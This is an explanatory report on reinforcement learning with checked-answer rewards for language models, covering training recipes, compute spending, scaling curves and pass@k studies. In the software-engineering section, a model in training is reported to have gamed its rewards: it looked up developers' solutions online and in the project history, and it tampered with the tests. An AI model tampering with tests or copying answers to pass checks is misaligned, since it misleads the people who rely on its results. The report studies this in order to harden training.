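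The rising curve combines the effects of more reinforcement learning with those of better base models, longer answers and fixes to the training software. When Microsoft had better pretrained or mid-trained models during the climb, it switched to them and used self-distillation to carry over the progress so far. The final scores come from the merged model, after further SFT and another round of reinforcement learning.

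Comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with R1-Zero has the same problem, because the two projects differed in pretraining data, mid-training, prompts and model design. Neither team ran a full-scale controlled comparison that would isolate what the outcome rewards contributed.

Other recipes from 2026 differ in how easily the effects of each part of training could be separated. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, the Chinese model GLM-5 went through SFT and then separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Scores after each stage, like those DeepSeek published for R1, would show what each one added. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, combined vision, coding, reasoning and agent tasks in one stage, which makes the effect of a single kind of reward much harder to isolate.

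### Software engineering

DeepSeek had used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and its new model was not much better at it than the earlier one. Microsoft made software engineering the main subject of its second climb. It started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from public GitHub projects. Filtering left 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue, and Microsoft turned 265,617 of these into working training environments.

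In each environment, the model could read and edit files and run commands. To earn the reward, its changes had to make the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. The finished model solved 73.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified and 52.8% in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The team also included math, science and competitive programming problems in this reinforcement learning run, which made training steadier and improved results on software and tool use. The software and tool tasks had no clear effect on results in math, science and competitive programming.

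These rewards came from running programs, but the model still found ways to cheat. Reviews of its attempts turned up three:

- searching the internet for the original developers' solution
- looking for it in the project's stored history
- tampering with the tests

The team restricted internet access, deleted later changes from the history and restored the test files before grading. They acknowledge that some tricks are still hard to prevent, such as altering the software that runs the tests. The developers had to keep repairing the checks as the model found ways around them, so Karpathy's description of verifiable rewards as "non-gameable" doesn't hold for this kind of work.

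### The same recipe with preference rewards

The third climb gives some evidence on whether the same recipe works with preference rewards. Its rewards came mainly from a reward model trained only on human preferences and from AI judges that followed written criteria. It also used verifiable rewards for instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit.

Microsoft AI found that the verifiable rewards were less prone to reward hacking, were less affected by reusing the same data, and helped keep training stable. The team gives no measurements for this comparison, but the finding fits the earlier results from ByteDance, where scores kept improving for longest on tasks with a verifier. Programmatic checks also helped correct the other rewards. AI judges tended to favor longer answers with more formatting, so the team penalized answers whose length fell outside a range suited to the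 prompt.

The reward model had a more serious weakness in judging safety. In an audit of answers from training, it gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. A 3 is only the middle of the scale, and the audit doesn't show whether safe answers to the same prompts scored higher. But if the team had averaged the reward model's score with a safety score, an unsafe answer could have earned a positive reward.

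The team instead gave the minimum reward to any answer that a separate AI judge considered unsafe, however well it scored otherwise. Adding a second model with a narrower task can make a reward more reliable even when no program can check the result.

In blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, raters preferred the finished model in 49% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45%. The finished model did better on conciseness and style, and the two were about equal in factual accuracy. This matches the earlier evidence that people's preferences can shift without a change in accuracy, but the comparison reflects all of the model's training, not just the third climb.

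### Merging the specialists

Microsoft combined the three specialist models by fine-tuning a single model on their answers. Interconnects considers this closer to the method used for R1 than to DeepSeek V4's token-by-token distillation. The shares of the three kinds of data depend heavily on whether one counts examples or tokens.

| Source of the data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
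| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Software agents and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The token shares in the last column mostly reflect the length of the examples, so a small share doesn't mean that preferences contributed almost nothing. An average STEM example was more than 20 times as long as an average helpfulness or safety example, because working through a hard problem can take tens of thousands of tokens, while a good refusal may take one sentence. Token shares don't measure how much each example changed the model's behavior, or how much compute went into the specialist that wrote it.

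Microsoft AI found that balancing the number of examples was what mattered, and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. It then ran a short final stage of reinforcement learning based on the third climb to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. The team had to keep a small proportion of STEM and coding problems in this stage, because without them the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning.

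## How much compute can outcome-reward reinforcement learning use, and what does it return?

In 2022, reinforcement learning used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did. By late 2026, some developers were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Experiments on math problems show that training on checked answers can keep improving a model through very long runs, but each gain takes more compute than the last. If the model and the set of problems stay the same, the score eventually levels off.

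### What developers spend

InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining. In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert compared the two stages for three later models in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
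| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

Some of these numbers are more certain than others. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure for DeepSeek than Lambert does, 100,000 GPU-hours or 3.75% of pretraining, though the share is small by either estimate. The lower figure covers only R1-Zero, while Lambert's probably also includes the later reinforcement learning for R1 itself.

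Beam is Reflection AI's first open model. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, describes the same reinforcement learning run as Lambert. The run used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, or 7.1 million GPU-hours, and produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's. Pretraining took less than four weeks on 6,144 of the same chips, so reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. GPU-hours leave out the ordinary processors that ran the model's practice tasks, a fleet that peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs.

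The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is the least certain. Its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert had to estimate the number. The ratio is also high in large part because pretraining used little compute, since the reinforcement learning run used only about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's progress to improvements at every stage, including more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run.

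The biggest American companies publish less, but SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm that follows the chip industry, has estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. In the version of the estimates Lambert presents, pretraining fell from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The rest goes to other work, such as answering users' requests. Other companies were slower to shift. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was under 5%.

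### What the spending figures leave out

GPU-hours overstate how much arithmetic reinforcement learning uses. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chip can process all of its tokens at once. A model writing an answer has to produce one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each one, so it spends much of its time moving data instead of calculating. Most of the GPUs in a reinforcement learning run write answers. In a typical experiment by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs did only this, and the other 16 updated the model. If a chip did a quarter as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, Beam's ratio would fall from 1.7 to about 0.4.

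The spending figures also cover more than outcome rewards. "Post-training" includes SFT and preference fine-tuning, and even a run on programming tasks may not rely on tests alone. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and on many of them an AI grader also judged the model's approach. The 55% in the SemiAnalysis estimate therefore does not measure spending on verifiable rewards.

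Heavy spending also doesn't prove that a method works well, because companies buy compute based on the return they expect, and they may be wrong. The shares also depend on how often a company pretrains a new model. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Running several rounds of reinforcement learning on one pretrained model lowers the pretraining share, even if each round adds little.

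The rounds seem to have improved OpenAI's models a lot. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of improvement only to post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. This is better evidence than a budget share because the base model stayed the same. But during those months OpenAI was also buying large amounts of new training data, and its models were reasoning for longer, so we can't attribute the improvement to compute alone.

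### A curve that levels off

To measure the returns directly, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on controlled experiments, most of them with an 8-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned the model on written-out reasoning, then trained it with reinforcement learning on math problems from a set of 53,000. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of correct attempts as its pass rate.

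After an early jump, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose that A is 0.61, R₀ is 0.30, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate then rises as follows.

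| Training so far (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain since the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | |
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 15.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 32,000 | 0.592 | 4.4 |

The additional 24,000 GPU-hours in the last row added less than a third as much as the first 2,000 did. Further training could add at most another 1.8 points.

The ceiling of 0.61 comes from the team's recipe, ScaleRL, but the other values are only illustrative. ScaleRL's fitted curve was steeper, with B at 1.92 and C_mid at 2,542. On that curve, the model makes about 93% of its possible gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours.

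The curve is mainly useful for prediction. The team trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve using only the first half of the run. It closely predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that prediction to 74%, which was still too high.

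This is a reason for caution about runs that still seem to be improving steadily. The middle of a sigmoid looks almost like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the long log-linear improvement that Microsoft AI reports for MAI-Thinking-1 is compatible with a ceiling at higher compute. The trend can't stay log-linear indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

Over-optimization can make answers worse in preference fine-tuning, but in ScaleRL's stable runs the pass rate on new problems flattened without falling. Rewarding checked answers alone didn't guarantee this. A recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit.

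### What changed the ceiling and what changed the speed

Some changes to a training recipe raise the ceiling on performance, while others only help the model approach it sooner. The team started with a simple GRPO-like recipe and tried one change at a time. Two of the changes raised the ceiling substantially.

- **Numerical precision:** Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduces the mismatch between the answer-writing and training programs that also troubled Microsoft.
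- **The update rule:** Clipping, as in PPO and GRPO, can drop a token from an update altogether. A rule called CISPO keeps the token and limits its weight instead. This gave a much higher ceiling than the rule from *DAPO*.

The ceiling also rose when the team left out groups with identical rewards, and when it stopped using problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The method of normalizing advantages made little difference. PipelineRL, which sends each new version of the model to the GPUs generating answers without waiting for them to finish their current ones, mostly increased speed by reducing idle time.

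The team then combined the best choices in ScaleRL and retested them by undoing one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. This time nearly all the ceilings were within 0.02 of one another, about as much as the team found identical runs to vary. Returning to the rule from *DAPO* slowed training, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77, but left the ceiling about the same.

The two sets of results suggest that unstable training was partly responsible for the first recipe's low ceiling. Once several fixes were in place, no single one was essential for the 8B model. Some may still matter elsewhere. For example, the precision fix still helped when the team trained a larger model.

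Changing the scale of training had a clearer effect. Each row of the table shows fitted values for ScaleRL with one change. Llama 4 Scout is a Meta model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Version | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
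| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who compared them with the standard settings after a short run would have chosen the worse option for a long one. The larger model had a higher ceiling and also improved faster early on. It overtook the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, not counting the compute needed to pretrain a larger model.

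These ceilings apply to problems like those in the training set. Scores on other tests usually moved in the same direction as the pass rate on held-out problems, but with small batches those scores stopped improving early while the pass rate kept rising.

### Larger models and repeated problems

Khatri and colleagues compared only two model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range, training 63 models based on Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 math problems. They used GRPO and measured the error rate L, the share of held-out problems that the model got wrong. For a model with N parameters and a training budget of C, it followed this formula:

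log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns. If k is 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79. An error rate of 50% would fall to 40% after one tenfold increase and to 32% after a second.

Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank with size:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half of the maximum efficiency, K_max. Doubling its size from 4N₀ to 8N₀ raises efficiency only from 80% to 89% of K_max. In the experiments, the benefit of greater size faded beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32B model did better than the 72B model because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models, although they reached lower scores than Qwen models of similar size.

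Unlike ScaleRL's curve, this formula has no ceiling below 100%. Each fits its own team's data very well, so the difference probably comes from how far each team trained. Tan and colleagues say their straight lines cover the period of rapid improvement. A power law can fit that period and still fail later, as one did when Khatri and colleagues tried it on their longest run. The formula from Tan and colleagues is therefore better for comparing models while they are improving rapidly than for estimating where their performance will level off.

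The team also tested whether developers need a constant supply of new problems by training on smaller sets of problems, repeated more often, while keeping the total amount of training the same. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting, meaning that the model did worse on problems outside the training set.

### How to divide a sampling budget

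Two runs with the same compute can also produce different results because they divide it differently. In Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, the budget is the total number of rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × updates to the model

With a budget of about a million rollouts and 32 problems per batch, a developer could sample 8 rollouts per problem and update the model 4,096 times. With 512 rollouts per problem, the same budget would allow only 64 updates.

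To find the best division, the team ran about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main experiments used a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones. The starting model solved each easy problem 30% to 60% of the time and each hard problem about 6% of the time or less.

With a small compute budget, making few attempts per problem and updating the model often worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts rose and then leveled off. This happened at 512 attempts on the easy set, although the team tried up to 2,048, and earlier on the hard set.

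Larger groups help partly because training on one problem can interfere with another. On the easy set, the model's success rate fell close to zero on some problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time before training. This was more common with 8 attempts per problem than with 128. More attempts make each update more balanced across problems, so the model is less likely to improve on some by getting worse at others.

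Larger groups mostly made the model more consistent on easy problems, raising the share it got right in all four attempts. On hard problems, they mostly raised the share it got right at least once in four attempts.

Smaller groups work better on hard problems, even though a large group is more likely to catch a rare success. Very large groups use a lot of compute on problems that the model still never solves. Smaller groups leave more updates for the problems it sometimes solves, which raised average accuracy more than catching extra rare successes did. Microsoft used its filters for a similar reason.

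ScaleRL's results were much less sensitive to group size, but Khatri and colleagues tested only groups of 8 to 32 attempts per problem. They also kept the total batch size fixed, so larger groups meant fewer problems in each batch.

How predictable the returns look also depends on the measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found that, for agents trained to play two computer games, an Elo score could be extrapolated to much larger amounts of compute, unlike the average reward per game.

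### The argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning is a poor use of compute. Part of the argument concerns information. A rollout may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but if the verifier only reports whether the final answer is correct, the whole rollout yields at most one bit, the amount of information in a coin flip. The average amount depends on p, the model's chance of success:

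information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, the result carries one bit of information. At 10% it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08, because the result is almost always the expected failure.

In pretraining, every token provides some information. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 25%, seeing that token provides two bits. At that rate, a text of 10,000 tokens provides 20,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail result for a rollout of the same length provides at most one bit. The gap widens as tasks get longer, since an agent may work for hours before it receives a result. The results of all 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would fit in less than one megabyte.

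Ord also argues that much of the apparent benefit comes from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In October 2025, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He first estimated how much better the newer model was when both wrote answers of the same length, then how much it gained from writing longer ones.

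| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

On these tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement. On MATH, it used up to 30 times as many tokens.

While reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute, developers could expand it without raising the total much. At DeepSeek R1's ratio of 5%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total by only about 43%. At Beam's ratio of 1.7, the same increase would make the total almost seven times as large. Ord estimates that developers relying on reinforcement learning alone would need about 100,000 times as much total training compute to get the benefit that a hundredfold increase in pretraining used to bring.

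### Replies to the efficiency argument

The weakest part of the argument is the count of bits, because bits are not equally useful. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns names, wording and other details that do little for reasoning, whereas the single bit from a rollout shows whether the model's own approach to a problem worked. Training on less than a megabyte of such results raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points. This would be less surprising if the base model already had most of the ability and training mainly selected it. Pass@k results can help test whether that is what happened.

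The table also separates the effects of training and longer reasoning too cleanly. A model may not make good use of 30 times as many tokens unless it is trained to, so some of the gain in the last column is due to reinforcement learning. Ord accepts that the training makes longer reasoning productive, but longer reasoning still adds to the cost of every use.

But reinforcement learning can also reduce those costs. Reflection penalized Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way naively "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up is the easiest way to be brief. Antonoglou says a very large amount of reinforcement learning overcame this and taught Beam to solve tasks with few tokens. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis said early signs were that Beam would be among the most token-efficient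 open models at its level. Reflection has not published a comparison with a shorter training run, so it is unclear how much of the efficiency came from the extra compute.

Critics have also questioned the forecast. Ord estimates that a gain that takes ten times as much compute in pretraining would take several hundred times as much in reinforcement learning, while one critic guessed 30 to 100 times. Neither estimate comes from a controlled experiment. Even on the lower one, reinforcement learning would need much more compute than pretraining for any ability that both methods can teach.

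The strongest reply is that pretraining and reinforcement learning don't always teach the same things. Pretraining needs good new text, which is in limited supply and contains few complete records of an agent using software, making mistakes and recovering from them. If both methods taught the same skills, a developer might do best to use only 5% of its compute on reinforcement learning. It might still use most of its compute there because some valuable skills can't be learned any other way. On this view, low efficiency per token means that reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, but it isn't necessarily a reason to do less of it.

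Ord's analysis used a model from early 2025, before runs as large as Beam's, so the exact proportions may no longer hold. The claim about diminishing returns has held up better. ScaleRL's curve shows the same pattern with the model and problems kept constant.

### What raises the ceiling

Outcome rewards therefore saturate too, at least with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. One likely reason is that, as training continues, the model solves more of the problems on every attempt, and those that remain are often ones it never solves. GRPO provides no learning signal from either kind, so additional compute goes mostly to attempts that teach the model little.

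New problems can delay this. Cheng and colleagues found that with 6,000 problems, results kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, results improved only up to 256 attempts, and 512 led to overfitting. The difficulty of the new problems also needs to suit the model. When they trained only on problems the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the model became much worse at easier ones. Adding easier problems mostly prevented this.

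A stronger starting model raises the ceiling more directly, as Llama 4 Scout did in the ScaleRL experiments. A stronger model can solve some problems that a weaker one never does, so it has more to learn from. Better pretraining can therefore make later reinforcement learning more productive, and a developer who cuts pretraining too far may reach the ceiling sooner.

Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raise the ceiling, and a lab with more compute can do both. Good problems are harder to obtain. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to software and produced 21,336 usable programming tasks. Companies also sell imitation websites for agents to practice on, at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. In fields such as finance and medicine, labs pay specialists to design tasks and write the solutions, and some of those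 tasks have no answer that a program can check.

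## Does outcome-reward reinforcement learning create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

In experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, training on checked answers mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the model it was trained from often solves at least as many problems when both get hundreds of attempts. There are exceptions, and part of the dispute is about how rarely a model must solve a problem before it counts as lacking the ability.

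### What the training objective implies

The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which DPO also uses, shows what training should do in theory. If β is the weight of the penalty, π₀(y) the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and r(y) that answer's reward, the best policy is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, rewrite the objective for any policy π in terms of π*:

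β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. A success rate of p becomes:

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

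With 1/β = 5, the factor is about 148, which gives these results.

| Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The last row gives the theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model already has. But a model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model gives some probability to every token, and therefore to every finite answer, unless the sampling rules exclude it. In practice, the limit is whether a success appears in the rollouts. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 0.16% chance of including one.

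In practice, many developers also drop the KL penalty or make it very weak. At β = 0.001, the factor is e^1000, enough to turn almost any success rate above zero into near certainty. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective favors keeping the original mix of solutions, so a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that writes a variety of correct ones.

The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one until correct answers start to appear in its rollouts, so a long run may reach problems that produced no correct answers at the start. Sharing parameters can also cause the interference between problems that Cheng and colleagues observed. The ideal solution raises every success rate between 0 and 1, so it would raise pass@k at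 every k. So if a trained model solves fewer problems than its starting model at large k, the cause must lie in how training works in practice.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens often. They compared trained models with their starting models, using the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For math, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They also tested Qwen models from two other training projects, two programming models and a model that answers math questions about images.

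The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained models. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was much the same on programming and image tasks.

The team also ran GRPO itself, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others from the same collection.

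| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the pass@1 gain on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Pass@256 fell even on the problems used in training.

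The result was similar for individual problems. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in math, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, it had solved seven. One was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where a solution has to pass a full set of tests.

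Loss of variety explains part of the decline. When the team raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Distillation had a different effect. A 7B model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can teach a model solutions it would almost never have produced itself, whereas reinforcement learning has to start from the model's own attempts.

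These results are strong evidence about the runs that Yue and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because those runs were small. The longest one in the table had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and the team left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

### Counting only sound reasoning

One reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach correct answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. They use CoT-Pass@K, which requires both a correct answer and a sound chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

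The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the *DAPO* recipe. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8B DeepSeek model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest verdicts. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so contamination can't explain the gap there.

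Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49. GRPO therefore gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +0.61 and flawed ones about −0.61, even though the verifier checks only the final answer. This works only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. If a flawed shortcut usually gives the right answer, training can reinforce the shortcut. When the team repeated the *DAPO* training, the model learned to answer most of its easier training problems correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning.

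The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could find sound solutions within a few attempts, and it showed no improvement on Minerva. The judge's standard may also favor the trained model. Reasoning must be complete as well as correct, so a base model that skips steps could fail on a problem it can solve.

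The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues found sound base-model solutions to most of the hard problems they checked, but they checked only a few dozen. Wen and colleagues checked a larger sample with a less reliable method. Some of the base model's correct answers at large k are probably lucky, so ordinary pass@k understates what training adds. But even if the trained model finds more sound solutions in 1,024 attempts, training may only have raised the probability of solutions that the base model would find in 100,000.

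### Longer training, with gains and losses

Short training runs could also explain the missing gains. The 2025 paper *ProRL* argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. It trained a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using GRPO with several changes to keep the model exploring. It used a KL penalty to limit drift from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference with a newer copy of the model being trained, so the penalty didn't tie the model permanently to its starting point.

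*The Invisible Leash?* tested this claim on individual problems, and four of its eight authors had also worked on *ProRL*. Wu, Xuan and colleagues gave each trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts, from 1,024 to 16,384 per problem in most comparisons. They then counted how many problems both models solved, how many only the trained model solved, and how many only the starting model solved.

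| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. Chance affects the counts, since a problem that a model solves once in 8,000 attempts might count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next. But chance alone would make gains and losses about equal, whereas ProRL's second version lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

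Still, there were 48 gains, 39 of them outside math, on tasks such as logic puzzles, science and programming. On some puzzles, ProRL's first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. The starting model had probably seen less practice material for these puzzles than for competition math, which would leave it more to learn. OLMo 2, a weaker starting model, also had a larger share of gains.

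Most of ProRL's improvement was in reliability, and it was sometimes large. On a hard graph-coloring task, accuracy on one attempt was 12% for the starting model and 96% for ProRL, though both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the starting model solved 4% of problems on one attempt and ProRL solved 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

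Gains can be temporary. Over 300 steps of training, another 1.5B model solved more AIME 2025 and Minerva problems than its starting model at some intermediate checkpoints, but fewer by the end. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the number of problems that only the starting model solved rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number that only the trained model solved fell from 13 to 5. A developer who cares about pass@k at large k might do better to stop training early or combine checkpoints.

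Wu, Xuan and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same base model and dataset. At 256 attempts, SFT solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six math benchmarks, while reinforcement learning solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt and SFT solved 36.0%. At 256 attempts, SFT solved 66.9% and reinforcement learning solved 55.2%. Imitation can therefore produce broader coverage than reinforcement learning from the same data, but it was less accurate on the first attempt.

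### Help with problems the model never solves

GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so a model learns least from the problems that would extend what it can do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this by adding a little outside help. Their method has three steps, which they repeated three times.

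1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem. The number of attempts before its first success shows how hard the problem is for that model.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 hard problems. Half are problems that the student solves only after more than 32 attempts, and half are problems just beyond its reach at 256. The student imitates these solutions in a brief round of SFT.
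3. GRPO trains the student on a range of problems that includes some it can already solve, so that the batches still contain successes.

The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Their training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350, because the trained models solved 226 of those problems but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

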